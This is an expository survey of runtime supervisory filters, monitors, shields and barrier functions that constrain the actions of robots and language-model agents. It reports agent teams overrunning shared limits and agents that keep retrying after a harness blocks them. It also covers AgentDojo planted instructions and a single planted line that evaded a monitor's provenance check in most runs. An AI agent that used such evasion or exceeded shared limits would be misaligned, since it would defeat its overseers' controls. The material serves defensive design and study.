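# Runtime Supervisory Filters for Multi-Agent Systems: Constraining Trajectories and Constraining Single Actions

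## The supervisory filter and the system it watches

A runtime supervisory filter is software that sits between one or more agents and their environment. The agent may be a robot's controller, a human pilot or a language model that operates software tools. The filter checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. It passes acceptable actions unchanged and replaces or blocks the others, without modifying the agent. Engineers use such filters where they cannot verify an agent's behaviour in advance, as in aircraft with complex flight software, robots with learned controllers and, in the last few years, teams of language-model agents.

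Some of a filter's rules apply to single actions, and others apply to a whole sequence of actions. A run can break a rule of the second kind even if each action is allowed on its own. Suppose three agents share a budget of 4 units, and no single action may spend more than 2. Each agent in turn proposes to spend 2 units. A filter that checks only the size of each payment allows all three, and the team spends 6 units. A filter that also tracks the running total allows the first two payments and blocks the third.

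| Step | Already spent | Proposal | Within the limit of 2 per action? | Total if it goes through | Payment after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Agent 1 spends 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Agent 2 spends 2 | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | Agent 3 spends 2 | Yes | 6 | 0 |

The third payment is the same size as the others. Only what came before it makes it unacceptable.

Teams of language-model agents do run into this problem. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave three agents a task from TeamBench, a set of tests for agent teams. One agent planned, one ran commands and one verified the result, with a limit of 20 command calls for the whole team. The team exceeded this limit in all five trials, making between 57 and 72 calls each time. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, while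 their organisation tolerated $250,000 of exposure, meaning the loss that would remain after cancellations and refunds. A price alert then made buying attractive to all the agents at once. Every order passed its own check, yet exposure exceeded the limit in all 300 simulated runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. Ten agents stayed within the limit, but a thousand reached 48 times the limit. Because the shared alert is built into the simulation, these figures show how the failure grows with the number of agents, but not how often it happens in practice.

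A single agent can also break a rule through a series of actions that are each allowed. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, sketch a scheduling agent in a 5G network that gradually lowers the priority of public-safety traffic, without any attack on the system. Each change passes the local check, but the network eventually misses the recovery time that the rules prescribe.

### One cycle of the filter

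At every step the filter repeats the same short cycle, starting with an observation. It uses its observations to form the state, written sₜ for step t, which contains the facts its check depends on. In the budget example the state is one number, the amount already spent, so s₁ = 0. Physical systems need more numbers. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart. The state is eight numbers, which give the position and velocity of each aircraft in the plane. A filter also can't simply read the state off its sensors. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot's cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors work at different rates and with different delays, and that the world keeps changing while the computer calculates.

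A policy, π, is any rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. The base policy is the one that proposes an action, âₜ, to the filter at each step t. With several agents, the proposal is a joint action, which combines all their actions at that step. For the three agents in the example, âₜ = (âₜ¹, âₜ², âₜ³). They take turns, so their proposals are (2, 0, 0), then (0, 2, 0), then (0, 0, 2). If they had all acted at once, the proposal would have been (2, 2, 2), and the filter would have needed a way to choose whose payment to cut.

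The filter then checks the proposed payments by adding them to the amount already spent and comparing the sum with 4. Because the state includes the running total, the filter can enforce a rule about the whole sequence by checking the next action. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) uses the same method when it masks any action that would use more than the remaining energy.

The filter then issues aₜ, the action that will take effect. If aₜ differs from the proposed action âₜ, the filter has intervened; otherwise, the proposal has passed. This assumes that the filter can prevent the proposed action. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick.

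The action takes effect only now, and the system moves to the next state, which in the example is sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ¹ + aₜ² + aₜ³. This order matters a good deal. Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet once the observed loss reaches the limit. With instant observation, the fleet ended at a tolerable 1.03 times the limit. When the loss became visible fifty time steps late, the fleet ended at 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than with no shared control, because the purchases had already gone through.

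Last, the filter records what happened. The sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …), is the trajectory of the run. The amounts spent are 0, 2, 4, 6 without the filter and 0, 2, 4, 4 with it.

When agents act at the same time, checking the total and recording the new amount must be one indivisible operation. Otherwise agents 2 and 3 could each request 2 units while the total is 2. Both requests would pass because each fits within the limit on its own, and the team would again have spent 6. Mohammadi therefore has the ledger reserve the amount in the same operation that checks it, and confirm or cancel the reservation afterwards.

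### The three parts of a filter

Recent papers describe the parts of a filter in much the same way across applications. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial on filters in control engineering, divides a filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division for robots that learn while they operate.

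The monitor, Δ, takes the state and the proposal and returns a verdict, often a number that measures the remaining margin. For the shared budget, it can be Δ(s, â) = 4 − s − (â¹ + â² + â³). This gives 2, 0 and −2 at the three steps, and a negative value means that the proposal fails. The fallback policy, or backup controller, supplies an action when the base policy's proposal is unacceptable. In the example, it spends nothing. The rule of intervention connects the monitor to the fallback policy. In its simplest form, it executes the proposal if Δ is at least zero and the backup controller's action otherwise. Cao and colleagues observe that most existing filters switch in this all-or-nothing way. Theirs blends the two actions, giving the safe one more weight as the danger grows. Corrections also differ in how much they lose. With 1 unit left in the budget, cutting a payment from 2 to 1 would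 lose less than blocking it.

The monitor is usually the difficult part because it must check whether the system can keep obeying the rules, not just whether the next state breaks one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains the states that currently break no rule, from the safe set, which contains the states from which some available course of action obeys the rules from then on. The monitor has to keep the system in the safe set.

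In the budget example the two sets are the same, because the team can always choose to spend nothing. They would differ if the first purchase carried an unavoidable fee of 3 units, due at the end. After that purchase the team would have spent only 2 of its 4 units, but the fee would inevitably take it over budget.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* states a safety guarantee for a filter with a suitable backup controller. Suppose the system starts inside the set of states that the backup controller can keep safe, the filter rejects every proposal that fails the monitor, and the backup controller's own actions pass the monitor. Then the system stays safe at every later step. This follows by induction, because at each step either the proposal passes or the backup controller acts, and in both cases the system remains in that set.

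This argument uses no property of the base policy, which is the main reason filters appeal to engineers. As Hobbs and colleagues note, the proof does not get harder when the base policy grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when the base policy changes. The argument does use a model of the system, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real system departs far from that model.

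The base policy can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the jets had carried since 2014, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system has all three parts: a monitor that predicts collisions, a fixed recovery manoeuvre as backup, and a rule that leaves the pilot in control until the monitor predicts a collision.

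A filter that blocked every payment would also keep the three agents within their budget, but it would be useless. Basin and colleagues therefore require an enforcement mechanism to be sound, meaning that it prevents every run that violates the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not stop runs that comply. Control engineers have a similar goal to transparency when they require the executed action to stay as close as possible to the proposed one.

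### Reporting, training and permissions

A monitor that only reports is not a filter, though the software may be almost identical. *Global Coherence* compares the two. When Heng showed the agents a live count of the team's command runs, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five trials still went over 20. When the harness, the program that carries out the agents' tool calls, refused the 21st call, every trial stopped at exactly 20, and the harness refused between 1 and 32 further attempts in each. Five trials per condition, with one model on one task, are too few to estimate how often informed agents exceed 20. The absence of overruns under enforcement doesn't depend on sample size, because the harness made a 21st command run impossible.

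Some tools let the operator choose how the filter responds to a violation of each rule. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for language-model agents that use tools, the checker adds the proposed call to the record of the run and tests the extended record against each rule. Depending on the broken rule's severity, it halts the run, blocks the call and lets the agent try something else, or only logs a warning and lets the run continue.

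Training changes the base policy so that it proposes fewer bad actions, while a filter changes only what gets executed. Many training methods treat safety as a soft constraint, allowing some violations during learning in exchange for better performance later. Cao and colleagues argue that this assumes an agent may learn safety by violating it, which may be unacceptable with an aircraft or a heavy robot. The two approaches work well enough together, and the filter has to intervene less often when the policy is well trained.

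Access permissions determine which operations an agent may carry out on which objects. In the budget example, each agent has permission to spend 2 units, and the team overspends even though no agent exceeds its permission. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider treats access control as a special case of runtime enforcement. He also gives a rule that such permissions cannot express, because it allows both reading and sending but forbids a program to send a message after it has read a file. His mechanism enforces this rule with one bit of memory, which records whether the program has read a file. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) assumes that every practical enforcement mechanism known to its authors judges single actions against a fixed list of rules. This may be a fair description of much current software for agents, and Lotfi and Karim make a similar complaint, but it is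 too sweeping as a general claim because Schneider had already described a mechanism with memory.

### A warning about names

The field has no standard vocabulary. Authors call the base policy the primary controller, the nominal policy, the task policy or the advanced controller. "Baseline" is the term most likely to mislead. In papers on the Simplex architecture, which switches from an advanced controller to a simple verified one, the baseline controller is the backup. In other papers, the baseline is the policy that proposes the actions. "The system returned to the baseline" can therefore mean either that the filter took over or that it stopped intervening, and the reader has to check the paper's definitions to know which.

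### Where the idea comes from

Several fields arrived at the same arrangement, largely while working on their own problems. In control theory, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control in the 1980s for systems that change through separate events, such as computer operating systems. Their paper *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) surveys the theory. Their supervisor can disable certain events but cannot force one to happen, so it has no equivalent of the F-16's recovery manoeuvre. In computer security, Schneider worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a program step by step and terminating it just before a violation. *More Enforceable Security Policies* then extended the mechanism so that it could also suppress an action without ending the program and insert actions of its own.

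Aviation came to the idea because some software was too complex to verify for certification by the usual methods. The standards body ASTM published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* in 2017. The revised edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at the design stage. In its architecture, a safety monitor disengages the complex function and starts a recovery function when the complex function misbehaves or drives the aircraft towards an unsafe state.

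The extension to language models is recent. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed applying control engineering's filters to conversation. In its example, an assistant's advice leads towards a kitchen accident unless the filter amends it to specify a microwave-safe bowl. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) formally defined guardrails for generative AI in the same way as control engineering's filters, with a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. Its fallback policy looks for an action that leads back to safety, where many earlier guardrails would have refused.

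## Rules about trajectories and rules about single actions

Every filter acts on single actions. Even a filter that limits a team's total spending can only pass, change or block the next payment, because the earlier payments have gone through and the later ones do not exist yet. Constraining trajectories must therefore differ from constraining single actions in something other than the intervention itself. The difference involves three questions, which writers on the subject often treat as one.

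A rule can concern a single action, such as "no payment above 2 units", or the whole run, such as "no more than 4 units in total". To check a rule, the filter can use the proposed action alone, or also the current state, a record of the past, or a prediction of what could follow. Filters also differ in whether they keep their corrections small at each step or over a longer span. In the shared-budget example, the filter made the smallest change available at each step, passing two payments of 2 units and cancelling the third. If it had seen all three proposals at the start, it could have cut each payment to 4/3 units, leaving no agent without a payment.

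The answers are largely independent. The budget filter enforces a rule about the whole run, but its only information about the past is one stored number, and it minimises each correction separately. The term "per-action filter" therefore describes its corrections accurately but not its rule.

### When a violation becomes visible

Computer scientists call a rule a property if they can judge each trajectory without looking at others. The statement φ(τ) means that trajectory τ obeys the rule. A safety property is one whose violations show after finitely many steps. If φ(τ) is false, then τ has a finite beginning such that every trajectory with that beginning also breaks the rule. The limit of 4 units is a safety property, because a team that has spent 6 has broken the rule whatever it does next.

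A safety property can constrain a sequence of states as well as a single state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of each. One requires that the water in a tank never fall below 1 litre, which a monitor can check from the current level. The other requires a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, so the monitor must record when it opened.

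A rule is a liveness property if every finite trajectory has some continuation that obeys it. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give the example that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. A company that pays months later still complies, so a monitor can never report a violation. A monitor for such rules therefore needs a third verdict, "still open", besides "satisfied" and "violated". Adding a 30-day deadline makes the rule a safety property, because a monitor can then report a violation on day 31 if the company has not paid.

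Some rules are not properties. Suppose a program must not reveal a secret value x through its output y. If both are 7 in one run, that may be a leak or a coincidence, depending on whether y also follows x in the program's other possible runs. Schneider points out that removing runs can create a violation of such a rule. The set of all conceivable runs complies because x and y are unrelated in it, but the subset containing only the runs with y = x does not. Removing runs can never violate a safety property, so safety properties suit a mechanism that can only cut runs short.

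### Stopping, suppressing and inserting

Schneider describes such mechanisms with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a table of transitions between them, and it reads each step the program is about to take. If the table contains a transition for that step, the program proceeds and the automaton changes state. If not, the monitor terminates the program.

Monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has no information about the future, and the program might end at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Together, these requirements define a safety property. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. An automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but no automaton of this kind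 can guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing.

The converse fails, since there are also safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. Basin and colleagues compare two safety properties with time limits. The first forbids a login for three time units after a failure, and the second requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. A monitor can't prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can enforce the login rule by refusing logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the delivery rule, because after three time units without a delivery, the next tick of the clock breaks the rule, and the monitor can't stop the clock. Terminating the program only makes the delivery less likely. Schneider notes that termination would work if the limit counted the program's own steps instead of seconds.

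One might expect monitors that can do more than halt a program to enforce more rules. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), a longer version of *More Enforceable Security Policies*, compares four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, a suppression automaton can also drop single actions, and an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions. An edit automaton can do all three.

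How much the extra powers help depends on when the monitor must release actions. If it must let each action of a compliant run through before it sees the next one, and the program may produce any sequence of actions, then all four automata enforce exactly the safety properties. For example, a run might break the rule at step 3 and repair the violation at step 5. The monitor must intervene by step 3 in case the run ends there, but it must not intervene if the run continues to step 5, because the complete run complies. It cannot meet both requirements because at step 3 it does not know whether the run will continue.

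An edit automaton, which can hold actions back and release them later, can enforce any property of finite runs that a computer can check. It holds back the program's actions until the sequence so far complies, and then releases them together. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a customer who takes apples from a market must pay for them. The automaton holds back the action of taking the apples. If the customer pays, it releases both actions. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. A suppression automaton can't do the same, because it can't restore an action once it has dropped it.

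In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later extended the analysis to runs that may never end. They found that edit automata can enforce some liveness properties in this setting too. For example, an edit automaton can enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit, by holding back every action until the audit happens. Edit automata cannot enforce the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens, if the program can always open another before it closes the last. Such a run can comply with the rule even though some resource is open at every moment, so the automaton would never release anything.

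In practice, holding actions back often isn't possible. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. The monitor cannot wait to see how the program uses the reply before deciding whether to send the email, because there is no reply until the email is sent. Language-model agents often present the same problem, since they usually need the result of one tool call to choose the next. In those cases the strict timing applies, so the filter can enforce only safety properties. An agent that edits a draft copy of a document is an exception, because the filter can discard the copy.

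Information about the program can also let a monitor enforce more rules. Suppose a rule requires all files to be closed at the end. If every program on the system automatically closes its files on exit, a monitor that can only halt programs (a truncation automaton) may safely let a program open a file. Ligatti and colleagues show that such information lets even truncation automata enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

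### Adding memory to the state

The budget filter enforces its rule by keeping a running total in the state. Engineers can handle other safety properties the same way, by storing in the state whatever past information the rule depends on.

Instead of the total, the filter can store the remaining budget b, which starts at b₁ = 4. It passes the proposed payments if their sum is at most bₜ, and afterwards it sets

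bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − (the amount paid at step t).

The filter must subtract the amount paid, not the amount proposed. Otherwise it would count the cancelled third payment and arrive at −2, and if the organisation later added 2 units, the agents still could not spend them.

The same construction works with an automaton. Let q be the automaton's state and δ its transition table, so that δ(q, a) is the next automaton state after action a. The filter then works with the enlarged state (s, q), where s is the system's state as before, and the rule about sequences becomes a rule about which enlarged states the system may enter. The filter lets âₜ through only if δ(qₜ, âₜ) exists and is a permitted state. It updates q with the executed action aₜ, so that qₜ₊₁ = δ(qₜ, aₜ).

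This works because q contains everything about the past that the rule depends on. One payment of 2 units and two payments of 1 unit are different histories, but both leave 2 units, so the rule allows the same payments from then on and the filter does not have to distinguish them.

"Authorise before access" is a rule about order. For a single record, the automaton needs two states, "not authorised" and "authorised". Authorisation moves it from the first state to the second, and the filter allows the record to be read only in the second. With several records, the filter must store the set of those that have an authorisation.

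| Step | Authorised records | Proposed action | Verdict | Authorised records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Read A | Block | none |
| 2 | none | Request and receive authorisation for A | Pass | A |
| 3 | A | Read B | Block | A |
| 4 | A | Read A | Pass | A |

The proposals at steps 1 and 4 are identical, and only the contents of the memory differ. For n records the automaton has 2ⁿ possible states, one for each set of authorised records, but there is no need to draw them all. Schneider's own access-control example uses variables for users, objects and rights, with short instructions for changing them. Storing the set in the table takes one bit per record.

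### What the added state must satisfy

The construction helps only if the filter can observe the events it is supposed to record. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending that its author has listed, and a program may contain others "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Language-model agents add a further difficulty, because relevant events may exist only as text. Alamdari and colleagues therefore run a labelling step before the monitor to decide, for instance, whether a message confirms a payment. The monitor then evaluates the labels exactly, but any mistakes in them carry through to its results.

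In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) show how much rules about trajectories depend on what the logs record. They used a monitor for such rules to check logged runs from AgentDojo, a test collection in which planted instructions try to misdirect an agent. One rule required an approval before any deletion, but the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so the monitor flagged every deletion, whether or not it had been approved. Together, the five rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs. With these logs, the rules worked only as checks on single actions, and Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts.

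An attacker may also write to the history. In the same experiments, one planted line of text defeated a simple check of where data had come from in 94 to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The evasion stopped working when the monitor tied the data to the lookup that had produced it. The authorisation in a rule like "authorise before access" must therefore come through a channel that the agent and its sources can't imitate.

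The memory a rule requires must also be small enough for the filter to store. Schneider gives a rule that requires a variable to equal, at each step, the sum of all its earlier values. No fixed amount of storage suffices for this rule because the sum can grow without limit. He saw no sign that real security policies need unlimited storage, and rules about a budget or the order of events don't. Size becomes a problem sooner when the filter must analyse what could happen next. Ten rules with two automaton states each need only ten bits of memory, but their states can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the analysis may have to consider each combination together with every state of the environment.

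That analysis is necessary when a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Schneider's monitors don't need it because they can always stop the program, and a stopped program breaks no further rules of the kind they enforce. A moving vehicle can't always be stopped in time, as with the car two feet from the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. The environment moves first at each step, the system replies, and the system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The filter must keep the system in states from which it can win whatever the environment does. A shield contains the solution to this game, computed in advance.

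In the budget example with the later fee of 3 units, a filter that counts the fee in advance computes 4 − 2 − 3 = −1 and blocks the first purchase. Look-ahead needs a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a coarse model with few states, provided that it is conservative and includes everything the real environment might do.

### Averages over many runs

Even a complete record of one run cannot show whether a team meets a limit on expected cost. Such limits are common in safe reinforcement learning, where a learner maximises reward while keeping its average total cost within a bound. Suppose average spending per run may not exceed 4 units. A team that spends 2 units in half of its runs and 6 in the other half averages 4, so it complies. A team that always spends 6 does not comply, but any one of its runs could cost the same as a run by the first team.

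Either team could spend 6 units in a run, and the two runs could be identical at every step. A filter that sees only one such run cannot tell whether the team is keeping the rule, because the rule concerns the probabilities of all the runs the team might produce. The secret value x poses a similar difficulty, since it also requires a comparison with other runs.

The filter could instead allow at most 4 units in every run. This guarantees that the average stays within the limit, but it is stricter than a limit on the average. It would cut the first team's 6-unit runs to 4 units and lower its average to 3, although the team's original behaviour was acceptable. The filter could also keep a running total across many runs. This is workable and treats the whole series as the unit being constrained, in place of the single run, but it limits the observed average, which may differ from the expected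 one.

### The case for trajectory assurance

*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi et al., 2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that checks on individual actions are the wrong foundation for the safety of language-model agents. According to the paper, tool protocols determine which actions an agent can carry out, while laws, technical standards and company policies determine which sequences of actions it may carry out, and no deployed mechanism connects the two. Runtime guards check each action without regard to how the system's state has changed over a long run. The paper concludes that future systems must verify the whole execution.

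They mainly criticize guards without memory, so their complaint is about the evidence a guard uses. This doesn't show that checking the next action is inadequate, since the check can include memory. Their description of current guards also has exceptions. They mention work that enforces hand-written rules over time, and Kekatos and colleagues note that some rule engines for agents keep state and can encode a limited history with enough custom code. Kekatos and colleagues think these engines lack a common language for such rules.

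One of the paper's two examples is the 5G agent that gradually lowers the priority of public-safety traffic. The paper gives no figures, so suppose that after an outage 12 units of data are waiting and must go through within 4 seconds. Public-safety traffic starts with a capacity of 6 units per second, and each change removes 1 unit per second, which the local check allows. As capacity falls from 6 to 5, 4, 3 and 2, the recovery time rises from 2 seconds to 2.4, 3, 4 and 6. A filter that stores the current capacity and calculates the recovery time before each change would block the fourth change.

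The filter can therefore handle this example by storing one more number and doing one division. But it has to act before the outage begins. After that, as with the delivery rule of Basin and colleagues, the passage of time causes the violation, and blocking actions can no longer prevent it. The filter must therefore protect capacity in advance, based on an assumption about how bad an outage can be. If 20 units of data are waiting instead of the assumed 12, the filter will have permitted a capacity of 3, and recovery will take almost 7 seconds.

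In the clinical example, an agent moves several hospital discharges earlier. Each change is justified on its own, but together they violate an observation requirement in a care pathway, the prescribed course of treatment. Suppose each of ten patients must be observed for 18 to 30 hours, and all ten for at least 240 hours in total. If the agent discharges every patient after 20 hours, each discharge passes the individual check, but the total is only 200 hours.

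A filter with a running total can prevent this too, provided it checks at each discharge whether the remaining patients, at 30 hours each, could still make up the difference. After six discharges at 20 hours the total is 120, and the last four patients can add exactly 120 more. The filter therefore allows the first six discharges and then has to keep each of the last four patients for the full 30 hours. This meets the requirement, and each correction was the smallest possible when the filter made it, but keeping every patient for 24 hours would also have met it. Memory and look-ahead secure the total, but the filter must also plan its corrections over the whole run to avoid leaving the longer stays to the last patients.

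Other parts of the argument hold up better under the test. The automaton can enforce only the rules that someone has written into it. Lotfi and colleagues observe that programs that use language models to turn standards into formal rules can't guarantee that those rules are complete, consistent or faithful to the original. A filter may then enforce its rules perfectly and still allow a sequence that the standard prohibits. They add that most test collections for agents contain no concrete policy, which makes such omissions hard to discover.

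They are also right that enforcement becomes harder when several agents cause a violation together. The shared budget was easy to enforce because one filter had a record of every payment. When an agent delegates work to another organisation's agent through A2A, a widely used protocol for communication between agents, it receives the result without seeing the other agent's memory or tools. A filter on one side then lacks the complete record it needs to calculate the total.

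## Choosing the smallest correction

Control engineers express the goal of staying close to the proposed action as an optimisation problem, which the filter solves at every step:

minimise ‖a − âₜ‖² over the available actions a, subject to f(sₜ, a) ∈ S.

The proposal is âₜ, S is the safe set, and f(sₜ, a) is the state that follows sₜ if the filter executes a. The squared distance between a and the proposal, ‖a − âₜ‖², is the sum of the squared differences between their components. If the proposal keeps the system in S, its distance from itself is zero, so the filter executes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter executes the nearest action that keeps the system in S. With 1 unit left in the shared budget, safe payments range from 0 to 1, so the filter reduces a proposed payment of 2 to 1.

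The designer has to choose how to measure the distance between the proposed action and the corrected one. A car's action might combine braking in m/s² with steering in rad/s², and an unweighted distance treats one unit of each as an equally large change. Weighting the components can correct this. In a joint action, the weights also affect which agent's part the filter changes most.

*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) divides such filters into a set of actions that count as safe in the current state and an operator that maps the proposed action into that set. Finding the set is usually harder than mapping the action into it, and the filter must run in a fraction of a second. Engineers therefore do most of the computation in advance and store the result in a function or a table that the filter can look up.

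### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state, with h(s) ≥ 0 on the safe set and h(s) = 0 on its boundary. The system can leave the set only through the boundary, so it stays inside if h never decreases there. A filter that applied this condition only at the boundary would have to act abruptly. The barrier condition therefore also limits how fast h may fall before the system gets there:

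ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes under action a. The function α is zero at zero and strictly increasing, so h may fall quickly far from the boundary, more slowly near it, and not at all on it. If every state in S has an available action that satisfies the condition, then h is a valid barrier function, and any sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies the condition keeps the system in S.

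Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall and the proposed action is to drive towards it at 2 m/s. Let h be the distance d to the wall, and assume for now that the robot can change its speed instantly. Driving at speed a reduces the distance at rate a, so ḣ = −a. With α(h) = 1·h, the condition becomes −a ≥ −d, or a ≤ d. At d = 1 m, the robot may drive at no more than 1 m/s. The filter minimises (a − 2)² subject to a ≤ 1 and returns 1 m/s.

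For many physical systems the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The rate of change of h is then ḣ = c + w·a, where c and w depend only on the state, and the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. Without limits on the action there is even a formula. The filter first calculates the proposal's margin, m = c + w·â + α(h). If m ≥ 0, it passes the proposal. Otherwise it executes

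a = â − (m/‖w‖²) w,

which moves the proposal by the shortest route to the edge of the permitted region. For the robot c = 0 and w = −1, so m = 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 and a = 2 − 1 = 1, as before.

If the robot keeps proposing 2 m/s, the filter keeps lowering its speed as the distance shrinks. After one second the robot is 0.37 m from the wall and moving at 0.37 m/s, and it never reaches the wall. This assumes that the filter recalculates continuously, since a robot that held 1 m/s for longer than a second would hit the wall. A filter that works in steps needs a condition on the next value of h. For half-second steps, the matching condition is that d must keep at least e^(−0.5), or 61%, of its value at each step, which allows 0.39 m of travel in the first step, at 0.79 m/s. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* notes that the stepwise version generally loses the convenient form of a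 quadratic program.

The result depends on both α and the wall. With α(h) = 2h, the filter would have left the 2 m/s unchanged, and with α(h) = 0.5h, it would have reduced it to 0.5 m/s. A robot that could stop instantly would be in no danger at 2 m/s and 1 m away, so the filter intervenes earlier than necessary, which makes the approach gradual. The "smallest correction" is the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition, which is a stricter requirement than staying in S.

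*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) shows how this choice affects safety and task reward. It describes simulations of a humanoid robot that had to follow walking commands without entering protected areas, with a barrier filter on its velocity. With α = 0, which forbids any approach to a protected area, 99.95% of runs were safe and the average reward was 2,094. With α(h) = 5h, the reward rose to 2,373, but only 94.8% of runs were safe. With an intermediate value, α(h) = h, 99.71% of runs were safe and the reward was 2,362, so the robot gained most of the increase in reward with little loss of safety.

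### The safety value function

A real robot can't change its speed instantly. Suppose it can brake at no more than 1 m/s². Its state is now the pair (d, v) of distance and speed, its action is an acceleration, and whether it is safe depends on whether it can still stop. From speed v it needs v²/2 metres, so the closest it must come to the wall is

V(d, v) = d − v²/2.

This is the safety value function for the example. In general, let l(s) measure how far state s is from breaking the rule, with negative values for states that break it. Then V(s) is the lowest value l reaches over the whole future when the controller acts to keep that minimum as high as possible. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from optimal control theory, computes V. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, since a violation is unavoidable from any other state.

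In discrete time V satisfies the equation

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

A state's value therefore cannot exceed its present margin or the best value it can reach next. A computer can start with V = l on a grid of states and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

The filter that goes with this function is very simple:

execute â if V(s) > 0, and π*(s) if V(s) ≤ 0,

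where π*(s) is the action that raises V fastest. Engineers call it the least-restrictive filter because it leaves the base policy alone until the last possible moment. If the robot cruises towards the wall at 1 m/s, the filter does nothing until the distance is half a metre, and then brakes at full strength for one second. A filter that holds the speed below the distance starts braking at 1 m and eases off as the robot approaches.

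Such sudden interventions are typical. When the dynamics are linear in the action, the fastest way to raise V is almost always an extreme action. The car in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² and change its turning rate by up to π rad/s², and its optimal safety controller always sets both to one of their limits. Near the edge of the track, a slight turn might have been enough. If the base policy keeps driving the car back towards the boundary, control can switch rapidly between the base policy and the safety controller, making the car jerk. Borquez and colleagues therefore use the value function to find all the safe actions in a state, then project the proposed action onto that set or a part of it, which can give smoother control.

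The grid takes a lot of computation. The car has five state variables, and the tutorial's grid for it has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million. Each further variable multiplies this number again. According to the tutorial, up to six variables are manageable on ordinary hardware, while *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit below five. For a rocket with six variables, Borquez and colleagues instead trained a neural network to approximate V, which took about two hours, and then calculated a statistical bound on its error. Learned value functions of this kind have since been extended to text.

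The definition also allows for disturbances, in which case V is the margin that the best control can secure against the worst disturbance. If a wet floor might halve the robot's braking, V becomes d − v², and at 2 m/s the robot must keep 4 m from the wall instead of 2 m. Computing V then means solving a game between the controller and its surroundings, much like the game used to construct a shield.

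### Shields

A shield suits systems with finitely many states and actions, where "nearest safe action" often has no clear meaning. For example, a valve that can only be open or closed can't be adjusted slightly.

Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield from an automaton for the rule and an automaton for the coarse model of the environment. A state g of the game is a pair, with one state from each automaton. After an observation o from the environment and an action a from the system, the game moves to δ(g, o, a). To find the winning region W, the computer starts with all safe pairs. It deletes every pair from which the environment can make some observation that leaves the system without an action into the remaining set. Each deletion may expose other pairs, so the computer repeats this until nothing changes. The shield then follows a fixed rule:

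execute â if δ(g, o, â) ∈ W, and otherwise a stored action a′ with δ(g, o, a′) ∈ W.

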